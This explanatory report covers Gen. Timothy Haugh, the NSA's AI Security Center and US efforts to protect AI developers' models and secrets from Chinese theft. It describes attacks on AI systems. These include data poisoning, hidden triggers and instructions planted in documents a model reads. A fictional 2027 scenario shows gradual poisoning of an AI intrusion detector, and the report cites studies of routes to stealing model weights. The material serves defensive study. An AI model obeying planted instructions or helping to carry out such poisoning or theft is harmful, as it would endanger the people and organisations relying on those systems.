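# Gen. Timothy Haugh on protecting the US AI industry from foreign theft and espionage

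## Who is Timothy Haugh, and how did the NSA come to help protect AI companies?

Timothy D. Haugh is a retired US Air Force general who led both the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command from February 2024 to April 2025. The NSA collects foreign signals intelligence and secures the US government's most sensitive networks, while Cyber Command is the military command for operations in cyberspace. While in those posts, Haugh argued that the NSA could help American AI developers protect their models and trade secrets from foreign states, especially China. His predecessor in both jobs, Army Gen. Paul Nakasone, was already warning AI companies about foreign theft in the spring of 2023, and he announced an NSA center for AI security that September. Because the two men held the same posts back to back, Nakasone's statements are easy to misattribute to Haugh.

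### Career and dismissal

Haugh spent almost his whole career in intelligence and cyber operations. He studied Russian at Lehigh University, received his commission in 1991 and trained as a signals intelligence officer, according to the Department of War's biography, *General Timothy D. Haugh*. By 2007 he was commanding a network warfare squadron at Fort Meade, the Maryland base where the NSA and Cyber Command are headquartered. He returned in 2016 as deputy commander of Joint Task Force-Ares, Cyber Command's campaign against the Islamic State, and then became the command's director of intelligence. From June 2018 he led the Cyber National Mission Force, whose teams track foreign hackers and try to block their attacks. That year he also ran the joint effort with the NSA against Russian interference in the midterm elections. He then led the Air Force's cyber arm for almost three years and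 became Nakasone's deputy at Cyber Command in August 2022.

The Senate confirmed Haugh to lead the NSA and US Cyber Command in December 2023. He took over from Gen. Paul Nakasone on February 2, 2024 (NSA, 2024), and served for fourteen months.

On April 3, 2025, the Trump administration removed Haugh and reassigned his civilian deputy at the NSA, Wendy Noble. *NSA Director, an Air Force General, Fired with No Cause Stated* (Air & Space Forces Magazine) reports that the Pentagon's spokesman thanked Haugh for his service and gave no reason. Most public information about the motive concerns Laura Loomer, a far-right activist who had visited President Trump in the Oval Office shortly before the removal. She wrote online that Haugh and Noble had been "disloyal to President Trump" and thanked the president for acting on her vetting material. She also claimed that Haugh had been hand-picked by Gen.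 Mark Milley, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff who had fallen out with Trump. *Trump fires NSA chief, far-right activist takes credit* (Hubenko, 2025) notes that she offered no evidence of a tie between the two generals.

Anonymous officials gave CBS News a similar account for *Gen. Timothy Haugh, head of NSA and Cyber Command, is fired*. They said that Loomer had played a role, that others around Trump had also pushed for the removal, and that Haugh's perceived closeness to Milley had counted against him. When reporters asked Trump whether Loomer had recommended the firings, he said that "sometimes I listen to those recommendations." Haugh later said he was "absolutely not" disloyal, in the interview reported in CBS News' *Ousted NSA head Gen. Tim Haugh on his firing*. The White House did not answer the program's questions. The Loomer explanation is therefore likely but unofficial.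 None of these accounts connects the firing to AI or to the NSA's dealings with companies.

Democrats in Congress and at least one Republican, Rep. Don Bacon, condemned the decision. Bacon, a retired Air Force brigadier general, wrote that Haugh had been doing "a superb job" and that removing him would set back American cyber and signals intelligence operations.

### One officer, two organizations

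The NSA's two core missions are signals intelligence, which means intercepting and interpreting foreign communications, and cybersecurity, which means keeping foreign states from doing the same to the United States. The agency argues that the two belong together because people who watch foreign hackers at work know best what defenders should look for.

The NSA's defensive mission covers three things, according to its yearly cybersecurity review (NSA, 2023): national security systems (networks that carry classified information or are otherwise critical to military and intelligence work), the Department of Defense, and the defense industrial base, meaning the companies that design, build and maintain the military's equipment. A company that trains a commercial chatbot belongs to none of these unless it also does business with the Pentagon.

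Senators raised that gap with Joshua Rudd, the Army general who now holds Haugh's old posts, before they confirmed him. In its *Additional Prehearing Questions for Lieutenant General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence asked what the NSA should do for commercial networks outside the defense industrial base. Rudd answered that several agencies share the work and that the NSA's support for internet and cybersecurity providers helps spread protection across the country. He did not claim a general duty to defend private companies, and the NSA's help for AI developers has to fit within the narrower role he described.

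Cyber Command, the fighting side, defends military networks, supports commanders in the field and acts against foreign hackers who threaten the country. One officer leads both the command and the NSA partly for historical reasons. Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered the command's creation in 2009, and it began with people, equipment and other resources from the NSA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). It has since grown into a full combatant command, but its head still directs the NSA, an arrangement known as the "dual hat."

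Its defenders say that the two organizations work in the same foreign networks and need someone who can settle conflicts between them. Spying on a hacker's server and shutting it down are both useful, but shutting it down usually ends the spying. Rudd warned the senators that separate leaders could slow operations and misalign priorities. Haugh agreed, saying that a 2022 study sponsored by the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence had found that protecting the country would be "more costly and less decisive" under two leaders. Haugh held both jobs when he said this, and the government had commissioned the study about itself.

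Some critics inside the intelligence agencies think that Cyber Command hoards the NSA's resources, and others dislike having a uniformed officer run the world's largest spy agency, according to The Record. Advisers to Trump considered splitting the two before his second term, though his administration has since accepted the existing arrangement. Congress is still considering the issue, and the Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of a Potential Cyber Military Service* (2026) treats it as part of the current debate over whether to create a separate military service for cyberspace.

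Because of the dual hat, the official who warns an AI company about foreign hackers also receives the intelligence on those hackers and commands forces that can act against them. A company's own security chief has no comparable intelligence or forces.

### What an AI company has that is worth stealing

*Super Intelligence Security Center*, the NSA's current web page for the center that Nakasone announced under another name, lists training data, training frameworks, models, their capabilities and the whole development process as things to protect.

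The most obvious target for theft is a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts repeatedly until the model performs well. Whoever copies them can run the model without paying for the research, data or computing time needed to develop it. A thief can also train the copy further, such as to remove the developer's restrictions on dangerous uses. A file of 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about 140 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive.

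Training methods can be as valuable as model weights, or more so. Stolen weights give a thief one model, which will become outdated. Knowing how a developer chose its data, how it kept a large training run stable and which ideas failed would help a rival build the next model too. Much of that knowledge is in code and internal documents, but some is only in engineers' heads.

Data covers both what a company has gathered and cleaned for training and what its customers type into the product, which can itself be sensitive. In April 2023 Defense One's *The NSA Is Warning AI Startups* cited an analysis by the security firm Cyberhaven that found as much as 11 percent of what employees put into ChatGPT and similar tools was proprietary or confidential. Some AI companies also design their own chips. Those designs are especially valuable to China because Washington has restricted sales of the most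 advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers since 2022.

There are three main ways to get at all this, and they call for different defenses.

- **Network intrusion.** Hackers get in through a stolen password or a software flaw, work their way to the machines that hold the code or the weights, and copy them out. This is the route on which a signals intelligence agency has most to offer, since it may already know the group, its servers and its habits.
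- **Insider theft.** An employee or contractor with legitimate access takes the material. There may be no break-in to detect, so the defense depends mostly on limiting who can reach what and on noticing unusual copying. Foreign intelligence can still help if it reveals who is recruiting.
- **Distillation.** One developer trains its model on the outputs of another's. It sends the stronger model a very large number of questions, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The copy gains some of the original's abilities, though not its weights, and nobody has to break into anything.

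Developers also routinely use distillation on their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones. The dispute is over rivals who distill another company's model in violation of its terms of service, often through accounts that hide who they are. Blocking them mostly means spotting suspicious customers, which is quite different from the NSA's traditional work. In the 2023 remarks that follow, Nakasone spoke of "intellectual property" and "AI capabilities" in general and did not distinguish between the ways they might be taken.

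### Nakasone's warnings and the AI Security Center

The first clear public statement came on April 27, 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, before a House subcommittee on intelligence and special operations. Rep. Jeff Jackson of North Carolina had suggested that AI might help America's adversaries more than America by letting them catch up. Nakasone replied that the government needed partnerships with private companies because they were driving the technology. He added that the NSA had told "a number of the U.S. companies" to secure the intellectual property behind their AI, "because this will be a target of our adversaries." The full exchange is in the House Armed Services Committee's *A Review of the Defense Intelligence Enterprise's Posture and Capabilities* (2024).

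In his short remark, he did not name the companies, describe a case of theft, or name China. Defense One's report on the hearing acknowledged that he had not named China, but its headline put "China Is Coming For You" in quotation marks, as if the NSA had used those words. The hearing's strongest statement about China came from another witness, Lt. Gen. Scott Berrier, who led the Defense Intelligence Agency. He accused China of "the largest theft of intellectual property in the history of mankind." He was describing thirty years of Chinese activity across the whole economy and did not single out AI.

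Over the summer the NSA carried out a 60-day study of what AI meant for its future, which Nakasone described at a conference on September 5, according to MeriTalk. Staff first looked at how the agency used AI and where else it could, and about a third of the uses they identified were for routine business such as accounting. They also talked to experts at leading American AI companies about foreign hackers' techniques and what the companies should watch for. The last part of the study covered safeguards, about which Nakasone had more questions than answers. So by September the NSA's contact with AI companies went beyond warnings, though Nakasone is again the only source for this.

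Nakasone announced at the National Press Club in Washington on September 28, 2023, that the NSA would gather its scattered work on AI security into one AI Security Center. He said the study had found a "clear need" for this. He also said the NSA had "particular responsibilities" because it oversees the security of national security systems and already had close ties to defense companies, as Matishak reported in *NSA is creating a hub for AI security, Nakasone says*.

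Reporters described the study's findings differently. In the version that matters most for AI companies, Associated Press' *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023) says, in paraphrase, that the study identified protecting AI models from theft and sabotage as a major national security challenge. Defense One's *NSA to stand up AI security center* (2023) quotes Nakasone as saying that the military and its suppliers were buying and building more AI, and that he expected adversaries to start exploiting its weaknesses. That suggests the main worry was the safety of AI that the government itself would depend on, and theft from developers came second.

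The speech did address theft. Nakasone defined AI security as protecting AI systems from "learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing." An attacker might corrupt the training data, trick a finished model into harmful actions or get it to disclose secrets. In the fuller quotation that Breaking Defense printed, he widened the definition to cover "digital attacks, theft and damage." He also said the country must make sure that foreign actors "can't steal America's innovative AI capabilities." He argued that the United States led in AI but could not take its lead for granted. Adversaries had used stolen intellectual property for decades, he said, and would now try to "co-opt our advances in AI" (Clark, *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*, 2023).

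The center's official end goal was the secure development and use of AI in national security systems and the defense industrial base. It was also tasked with helping industry understand and prevent threats to its intellectual property. Nakasone put the center inside the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, the NSA's office for voluntary work with private companies, because he said AI security "is principally a cybersecurity responsibility." He had told Congress in April that this office was already in regular contact with more than 300 defense companies, and by the end of the year the NSA counted over 750 partnerships across industry and government. He did not say who would lead the new center, how large it would be or when it would be fully running.

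Haugh was deputy commander of Cyber Command at the time, waiting for the Senate to confirm him. When he took over the following February, the center was four months old. The NSA listed it among Nakasone's achievements and said only that he had "announced the formation" of it.

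## What did Haugh say about AI theft and competition with China?

Haugh's clearest public statement on protecting American AI is one sentence from a conference in September 2024. He often spoke about Chinese theft, but mostly in relation to defense contractors. His remarks on AI were usually about its use in elections, repression or military operations. Readers have to piece together his argument for protecting AI companies from China using remarks he made for other purposes.

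### The confirmation hearings, July 2023

Two Senate committees questioned Haugh in July 2023, while he was still Nakasone's deputy at Cyber Command. The Intelligence Committee went first, on July 12, and asked mostly about Section 702, the expiring law that lets the NSA collect the communications of foreigners overseas who use American services. In the transcript, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Open Hearing* (2023), Haugh mentions AI only as something the NSA was good at using. No senator asked him about the theft of AI, and he did not raise it. Michael Casey, the nominee to run the government's counterintelligence center, testified beside him and warned of China's "ongoing and massive effort" to steal American intellectual property.

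The exchange most relevant to AI companies was with Sen. Angus King of Maine, who said that about 85 percent of the targets in cyber conflict were in the private sector and asked whether a career officer could build trust with companies. Haugh pointed to the defense industrial base, where the NSA and companies were already sharing threat information and the agency had begun to provide some security services. He said that, if confirmed, he would look at "how do we scale that?" He did not say whether he meant only more defense contractors or companies in other industries too. Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand asked whether he needed new powers to protect hospitals and utilities. He did not request any, but said that the NSA had a critical role to play alongside the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI, and that there was "work to be done."

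The Armed Services Committee also sent him 120 written questions, six of them about AI. His answers are in *Advance Policy Questions for Lieutenant General Timothy D. Haugh, USAF* (2023). He expected AI to help Cyber Command find and exploit software flaws faster, and to help defenders hunt for intruders. He wrote that China and Russia both wanted AI for military decisions, weapons and autonomous vehicles, and that China had spent a decade building "a robust framework" for it. He wrote nothing there about China taking American AI.

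A few questions later, Haugh wrote that the theft of intellectual property from American companies had "long been a problem," especially in the defense industrial base. His answer was about a certification program that makes defense suppliers meet basic security standards before they can win contracts, and he did not connect the theft to AI.

At the Armed Services Committee's hearing that month, Haugh warned about AI, and TechCentral ran Bloomberg's story under the headline "Likely new NSA boss warns of AI dangers." The dangers in the story were generative AI in the 2024 election and the possibility that China might export the AI it used for "information control," facial recognition and "dominating the population," as it had already exported the technology behind its internet censorship. Theft was not among them. He also said that the United States had an edge over China in AI. The warning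 about exports differs from a warning about theft because it concerns systems that China has already built, and better security at American AI companies would not stop China from selling them.

### Testimony and speeches in the first half of 2024

On April 11, 2024, two months into the job, Haugh testified before the House subcommittee where, a year earlier, Nakasone had described the NSA's warnings to AI companies. Haugh did not mention AI in his prepared remarks, *Opening Statement of General Timothy D. Haugh* (2024). He called China "a challenge unlike any our Nation and allies have faced before" and promised to protect the Defense Department and the defense industrial base, and to keep telling private companies what the NSA learned about foreign hackers' tools.

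Haugh spoke to Bloomberg Television on May 31 at a security conference in Singapore. He said that China was increasingly using its companies to find weaknesses in their own networks, and then using that knowledge against foreign countries and industries, according to Claims Journal's *U.S. Cyber Chief Sees 'Very Aggressive' Chinese Hacking Strategy*. He was again talking about hacking in general, but the remark explains why he treated Chinese companies and Chinese intelligence as parts of one effort.

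Haugh spoke most strongly about theft on June 25 at TechNet Cyber, a military technology conference. He said China was "engaging thousands of intelligence, military, and commercial personnel" to steal American intellectual property and disrupt defense companies. He described a "deliberate and sustained campaign" to challenge the United States technologically while putting its infrastructure at risk. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *China 'Actively' Working to Disrupt U.S. Defense Industry* (2024) reports that he also complained that cybersecurity was "not the top priority" for many defense companies, which concentrate on inventing and making things. He called the NSA's direct help for them "a pretty radical change" from past practice.

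The companies in that part of the speech were defense contractors. Haugh also talked about AI at TechNet, where he said that the NSA and Cyber Command were working on "cybersecurity for AI and AI for cybersecurity," which means protecting AI systems and using them to protect other systems. Potomac Officers Club's *CYBERCOM Commander*, which took the quotation from the magazine Signal, links the slogan to foreign cyberattacks but not to the theft of AI. So by the summer of 2024 Haugh had talked about Chinese theft and about securing AI in the same speech, apparently without connecting the two.

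### The Billington remark

He came closest to joining them that September, at the Billington Cybersecurity Summit in Washington. Speaking about the AI Security Center, he said that the NSA could "provide value" by working on AI security, both in "the protection of intellectual property" and in "defending those models to ensure that they're being used properly." The Department of Defense's *AI Security Center Keeps DOD at Cusp of Rapidly Emerging Technology* quotes these remarks.

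Protecting intellectual property means keeping outsiders from copying what a developer owns, such as its weights, code and training methods. When this fails, the harm is that someone else has them too. The original model still works as before, and the developer may not notice for months.

Defending a model so that people use it properly concerns how the model behaves in service. The danger is the kind of tampering that Nakasone described in 2023, which does not require copying the model. An attacker could, for instance, hide instructions in a document that the model will read, so that it gives a military analyst wrong answers. Haugh did not explain what he meant by "properly." He may have been thinking only of tampering, or also of ordinary customers who ask a model to help them break into a bank.

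The two tasks also protect different people. Theft mainly hurts the developer and, if Haugh is right about the stakes, the country's technological lead, while tampering hurts whoever relies on the model. The Pentagon would have to worry about tampering even if it used an open-weight model, whose weights can't be stolen because the developer has published them for anyone to download.

In practice, protecting AI models from theft overlaps with making sure people use them properly. Once a thief has removed the restrictions from a stolen copy, nobody can prevent its misuse. A rival that distills a model both misuses it and takes intellectual property.

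It is less clear whose models Haugh meant. The center's official goal concerned AI in government and the defense industry, and Haugh named neither commercial AI developers nor China in the remarks that the Department of Defense quotes. The best evidence that he meant such developers comes from a subordinate. The head of the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center told The Washington Times (2024) at the same summit that her team was forming partnerships with a few "big frontier companies" and would share what the NSA knew about foreign states targeting AI. Since the AI Security Center is part of her office, it is reasonable to read Haugh's "intellectual property" as including that of companies like these, but this is an inference from her words.

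### From Salt Typhoon to "60 Minutes"

By December 2024, Haugh's public attention was on Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against telecommunications companies and senior political figures. He discussed it on a panel at the Reagan Defense Forum on December 7, as Garamone (2024) reported for the Pentagon in *U.S. Cyber Command chief discusses challenges of getting intel to users*. Haugh said the question now was how the government and industry could "together enhance early warning." He thought cooperation with technology companies had improved but still had to produce results faster. Garamone's report does not mention AI, but the kind of partnership Haugh wanted for telecommunications is much like the one the NSA was offering AI companies.

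In late March 2025, days before his removal, Haugh appeared with other intelligence chiefs at the Senate's annual hearing on worldwide threats. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, gave the opening statement for all of them. She said China was improving its ability to steal sensitive information from the government and the private sector, according to GoTranscript's *Intelligence Community Leaders Discuss Global Threats*. She was presenting the agencies' shared assessment, which presumably reflected the NSA's view as well.

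After he retired, Haugh gave an interview to "60 Minutes" that aired on October 12, 2025. In CBS News' *China's capacity to hack the U.S. is growing, former NSA head says* (2025), the main targets he described were water systems, other infrastructure and telecommunications. He again warned about Chinese hacking in general, and about sabotage at least as much as theft.

### The argument, and how well it holds up

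Together, Haugh's remarks suggest a three-step argument: leadership in AI is a national security asset, China takes foreign technology through an organized state effort, and so the government should help defend the private companies that develop AI. Nakasone had already stated the first two steps in 2023, in the speech that Clark reported. Haugh supported each step at some point, but mostly did not say it was part of a case for protecting AI companies.

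**AI leadership is a security asset.** In his written answers, Haugh said that Cyber Command had to stay at the cutting edge of AI to keep its "warfighting advantage," and that AI could transform operations in cyberspace. This is plausible, but he mostly emphasized adoption. A military that is slow to use AI gains little from having the world's best AI companies in its own country, even if they guard their secrets well.

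The value of the lead also depends on its size. Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, estimated in November 2025 that the best Chinese models were probably about six months behind the best American ones. He spoke on a podcast with Christopher Chivvis of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, which was published as a transcript (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025, *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race*). If the gap is six months, stealing one model saves China about six months, but a state that could steal every new model would never fall further behind.

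Kahl estimated that about 75 percent of the world's high-end AI computing power is in the United States or controlled by American cloud companies, and about 15 percent is in China. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, so a finished model is worth more to a country short of chips. But that country would still need chips to run a stolen model for millions of users or thousands of analysts. Stolen weights would therefore help China most in uses that need a very capable model but relatively few copies of it, which may well include some intelligence and hacking work.

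**China takes technology through an organized state effort.** Haugh said this directly in his TechNet speech, and the subject was within his expertise. Outsiders cannot check the intelligence he described, and China's foreign ministry denies the general charge and says that China is itself a victim of hacking. Still, the other American intelligence agencies shared his assessment. The claim is weaker when extended from defense contractors to AI companies. China's interest in missile designs makes it likely that it also wants model weights, since both are valuable and hard to develop, but Haugh did not name an AI company that China had stolen from in any of these remarks, or say that one existed.

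**Defending private developers is therefore a government task.** This step in the argument needs the most support, because companies normally pay for their own security. Haugh's complaint about defense contractors suggests one reason to make an exception, which is that a company may not put security first. An AI developer whose weights are stolen loses some business but suffers only part of the harm to the country, so it will probably spend less on security than would be best for the country. A second reason is that the NSA has intelligence on foreign hackers that no company can lawfully gather for itself.

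Those reasons justify sharing intelligence, but they do less to justify anything more ambitious. Haugh was fairly open about the limits, telling the senators in writing that Cyber Command does not conduct operations inside the United States. The NSA does not collect data there either, as Garamone notes, so it may see hackers preparing abroad and then lose sight of them once they enter an American company's network.

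Haugh said that the NSA had published advisories in 2022 describing "this exact series of things" that it had observed overseas, but the Salt Typhoon hackers still got into the telecommunications companies. Garamone credits Microsoft with discovering the campaign. Private warnings to a handful of AI companies might work better than public advisories, since the NSA can be more specific and follow up. But telecommunications companies had long experience with government security agencies, and good information was not enough to protect them.

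Companies also share information with the NSA. Haugh wrote that they have "unique insights" from their routine business, and that what they share informs the NSA's foreign intelligence work as well as its cybersecurity. This makes the partnership more useful to the NSA, but it also gives companies a reason to be careful. At the Intelligence Committee's hearing, Sen. James Lankford urged Casey to make sure companies know their cooperation is voluntary, so that a victim of hacking is not "victimized by their own government."

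### Is AI a contest that the United States can win?

Haugh's first two steps treat AI as part of a competition with China. The strongest reason to see it that way is that China sees it that way too. Kahl argued that Beijing openly intends to dominate the century's most important technologies, including AI, and that only China has the means to displace the United States as the world's most influential power. He also worried that if people everywhere come to get their information through AI, Chinese models could expose them to the Communist Party's censorship and propaganda. Haugh's 2023 warning about exports of Chinese surveillance technology came from a similar concern about values.

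The objection is that nobody has agreed on what winning would mean. Chivvis asked whether anyone can reach the frontier of AI, given that it keeps moving, and how far the United States should go to stay ahead. Kahl accepted much of this objection. He said that Washington broadly agrees on the need to compete with China but has "no agreement about what the end state is." Some hawks hope to contain China until its government collapses, as the Soviet Union's did. Kahl thought such a policy was infeasible and "probably reckless," because it could lead to a war. Chivvis and Kahl were discussing American policy as a whole, and they criticized the framing rather than Haugh.

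Talk of "the AI race" also hides how many races there are. Kahl counted five:

- building the most advanced models
- spreading AI through the economy
- getting other countries to adopt one's systems
- putting AI to use in government, especially in national security
- a race to the bottom, which he said the United States should probably avoid

Protecting AI companies from theft, including theft of model weights, mainly helps with the first race. It would do little to get AI into American factories or government offices, and Kahl thought China was either much closer to the US or already ahead in almost every other race.

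A good reply to the objection is that a country can protect its companies' secrets without knowing how the competition will end. Kahl wanted the United States to keep control of its own future while accepting that China is "not going anywhere," and preventing theft fits that aim as well as it fits a plan for victory. Part of the case for preventing theft does not depend on rivalry. If anyone steals a powerful model and removes its safeguards, criminals and terrorists may eventually get it, which would be bad for China too. Haugh's sentence at Billington can be read this way, since he spoke of proper use and did not mention a race.

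The objection is stronger when protection does more harm. Tighter security can slow research, keep useful work from being published and put foreign-born researchers under suspicion, and many of the people who build American AI were born in China. An official who thinks the country is in a race it must win can justify almost any of these harms, while one who wants to keep a modest lead, or just to keep dangerous models away from criminals, would accept fewer of them. Haugh did not say in these remarks how much security he thought was enough, and he may not have needed to for voluntary intelligence sharing, which is a fairly small burden on a company.

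## How was the NSA meant to help AI companies defend their models?

The NSA planned to trade information with AI companies. The agency would tell developers what it knew about foreign hackers, developers would share information about their models and any suspicious activity on their servers, and the two would work out fixes together. This arrangement was better suited to preventing sabotage of the AI the government uses than to preventing theft from a commercial developer.

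The fullest account is "It Takes a Nation," by Tahira Mammen, Bradford Kline and Benjamin Wall, in the 2025 *AI Collaboration & Partnership* issue of The Next Wave, the NSA's technical journal. It covers roughly the first year of the AI Security Center (AISC), most of it under Haugh. The issue came out after his removal, and according to the journal, its writers' views are not necessarily the agency's.

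### What each side contributes

The AISC drew its staff from the NSA's cybersecurity and research directorates. They included data scientists, network specialists, analysts of foreign threats and people who worked with outside partners. National laboratories and university research centers supplied more specialists.

The NSA's main contribution was threat intelligence, some of it from classified sources, about who wanted to attack AI systems and how. Companies knew how they had designed and trained their models, how customers used them and what odd activity had appeared on their own machines. Each side's information is more useful when combined with the other's. For example, a company may see a strange login and not know who is behind it, but the NSA may recognize the hacking group once the company reports the login.

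In outline, the cooperation was meant to work like this:

1. The NSA learns from foreign intelligence that a group is interested in an AI system, or a company notices something suspicious.
2. The AISC and the company compare what they know.
3. AISC specialists try to reproduce the attack, to find out whether it would work.
4. The company repairs its product, and the NSA passes on the lesson, either privately to other partners or in public guidance.

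Mammen, Kline and Wall compare the repair to a software patch. They admit that the comparison is generous, because the industry has decades of experience finding and patching flaws in software and very little experience doing the same for models.

The NSA had already worked this way outside AI. At the 2024 Billington summit, Jami Wise of the agency's China Strategy Center described a case in which the NSA knew hackers were targeting a specific capability that a partner company offered. According to The Washington Times, the agency bought one of the devices for its experts to examine and worked with four companies to reduce the danger. An AI developer might be less willing to hand over an unreleased model than a manufacturer is to sell a device.

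Haugh made the general case for such partnerships in the spring of 2024 at the Ash Carter Exchange, a conference on technology and national security. Clark quotes him in *DOD Workforce, Industry Partnerships Key to Harnessing Innovation* as calling them "foundational to, really, our way forward," since Western industry had largely built cyberspace. Haugh said that companies' contributions to the NSA's public advisories gave the agency a fuller view of the threats, and that sharing at the unclassified level let it add partners quickly. But the most useful details, such as which server an attack will come from, are often ones the NSA must keep secret to protect its sources. Haugh was discussing cybersecurity in general, and generative AI came up as a technology for his own workforce to use.

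### Three focus areas and six kinds of threat

The AISC's first focus area was finding weaknesses, both in AI systems and in American networks that an adversary might attack with AI. Its staff tested how models responded to strange inputs and checked them for signs of tampering. The second focus area was turning information about threats into something defenders could use, partly through meetings where companies, academics and officials shared what they knew. The third was getting AI into national security systems safely, which meant writing standards, designing tests and overseeing evaluations of commercial products.

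The AISC sorted threats into six categories to give those meetings a common vocabulary. The first four are threats to American AI, and the last two come from adversaries' use of AI. The right-hand column below compares each category's definition with the problem of theft, and is not the NSA's work.

| Category | What goes wrong | Relevance to theft |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion or breakage | An unusual input makes a finished model fail | Little |
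| Data poisoning | Bad data teaches a model the wrong thing | Little |
| Inversion, leakage and privacy | A model reveals its training data or details of its design | Some secrets get out, usually without the weights |
| Management, integrity and assurance | Someone with access alters a model or plants a hidden trigger | Includes insiders, mainly as saboteurs |
| AI-enabled speed, scale and sophistication | Attackers use AI to break into networks | A possible means of theft |
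| Generated media | Attackers use fake text, audio or video to deceive people | Could trick an employee into giving up a password |

### The 2027 example

Mammen, Kline and Wall illustrate the partnership with a fictional attack on an American military base in 2027. The base's firewall uses AI to detect intruders, and its developer regularly retrains the model on new network traffic. A foreign hacking group obtains a copy and runs it in a lab, but can't get past it.

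The group decides to change what the model learns by creating harmless but slightly unusual traffic, which the model will classify as normal after its next retraining. Each batch is a little more unusual than the last, until the model accepts the traffic that the group needs for a real attack. After rehearsing this on its own copy, the group starts sending the same traffic to the base gradually over several weeks. It wants to reach the systems that fuel the base's missiles.

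The NSA's intelligence side has heard that the group has an unidentified intrusion detector and wants to know whether the NSA can poison it. New intelligence then identifies the product and includes samples of the group's traffic. An AISC analyst's team recognizes the samples as a harmless starting point and several poisoned variations of it.

The AISC already has a partnership with the developer, which sends an employee who has a security clearance and knows the product's inner workings. A team of government staff, contractors and allied specialists reproduces the attack and finds a way to remove the poisoned data before retraining. The developer turns this prototype into finished code and updates its customers' firewalls, including those at many bases, so the firewall blocks the group's attack when it comes.

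The story explains the division of labor well, but everything in it goes right: the intelligence arrives in time, the company is already a partner and has someone with a security clearance, and the fix works. The product also protects a military base, so the NSA's reason for helping is clear.

The group has a copy of the model from the beginning, which it may have bought, since the model is a commercial product. The defenders don't treat this as a loss. But for a company whose most valuable asset is an unreleased model, an adversary having a working copy would itself be the disaster.

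### How much of this would stop a thief?

None of the six categories is mainly about stolen weights. Leakage has the most similar effect, but it usually means extracting facts from a model by asking it questions. The integrity category covers insiders who might change a model, but a check for tampering would not reveal that someone had copied one.

The AISC may have left this gap because it wanted its categories to cover what was new. Copying a file from a server is ordinary hacking, which the rest of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center already dealt with. In the same issue of The Next Wave, David Trott, Tara Michels and Marina Dombrovskaya write that protecting weights "should be a high priority," but the measures they recommend there would not stop a thief from copying the weights. One is hashing, which shows whether someone has changed a file, and the other is a file format that prevents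 hidden code from running when someone loads the model.

The nonprofit research organization RAND (2024) examined the problem in much more detail. It interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. The list leaves out data poisoning, the attack in the NSA's main example, because RAND considered it unlikely to be part of such a theft.

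RAND did not study what governments could do to help, but its list gives a fair idea of where the NSA's intelligence would matter. It would probably help most with attacks that a state has to prepare abroad and that a company can't easily see coming:

- Hackers may exploit a "zero-day," a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. The NSA might have seen the same group use it elsewhere.
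- They may break into a supplier first and reach the AI company through its products. Intelligence about one supplier could protect several developers.
- A foreign service may bribe or blackmail an employee, or get its own candidate hired. The NSA might overhear the plan, though it would fall to the FBI to investigate inside the United States.

Intelligence would help much less with a badly configured server, a forgotten copy of the weights or an unsecured door. Companies can fix these without secret information, and a thief needs only one of them. RAND stresses that strong protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weakness against another.

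RAND also gives a good reason for companies to want the NSA's help. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company that plans its defenses from published cases will therefore underestimate what a state can do.

But a warning is only useful to a company that can act on it. RAND described five levels of security, each designed to stop a more capable attacker than the last. The third should stop criminal groups and insiders, the fourth most routine operations by leading state hackers, and the fifth most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND judged in 2024 that the fifth level was not yet possible, and that reaching it would likely require help from the national security community. The fifth level would involve completely isolated networks, eight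 independent layers of security and protection equal to that for top secret intelligence. The NSA has long secured classified networks, and its experience might help a company trying to reach this level more than information about hackers would.

In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's approach from model weights to research methods, which are harder to guard, and found 44 ways to take them. The experts they consulted thought routes that relied on people were highly feasible even for the least capable attackers. For instance, an engineer might say too much at a conference, which foreign intelligence would not prevent.

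### Did the AISC's job include commercial labs?

The AISC was formally responsible for AI in national security systems and the defense industrial base, so it covered a developer's models only where the government or its defense suppliers used them.

Even so, the AISC took a strong interest in commercial AI. Mammen, Kline and Wall write that its outside work dealt largely with commercial and open-source systems, especially those that adversaries could easily obtain and misuse, and that partners could learn about threats to their networks and to their "investments in AI intellectual property." They present this as a benefit to companies of cooperating, while the government's own interest is in protecting its systems and suppliers. So a purely commercial lab could get help against theft as a partner, but this was not the AISC's main purpose. Haugh's remark at Billington about protecting intellectual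 property is consistent with this.

The center's formal remit on the NSA's web page is unchanged, but the agency's contacts with commercial labs have grown. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the agency was holding extensive discussions with leading developers, though mainly about the government's access to their models.

### The public guidance

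The AISC could also help companies that were not partners by publishing advice. In April 2024 it issued *Deploying AI Systems Securely* with the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guide's short section on protecting model weights recommends keeping them in a vault or a separate, highly restricted part of the network, disabling communication hardware that the storage doesn't need, and making sure a model's interfaces return no more data than the task requires. Elsewhere the guide recommends encrypting the weights and requiring two people to access them.

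This is sound advice, and much of it agrees with RAND's. But the guide is for organizations that run AI systems built by someone else, and according to the press release, NSA (2024), its intended users are defense companies and owners of national security systems. A lab that develops its own models has a harder problem, because many of its researchers need to work with the weights. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

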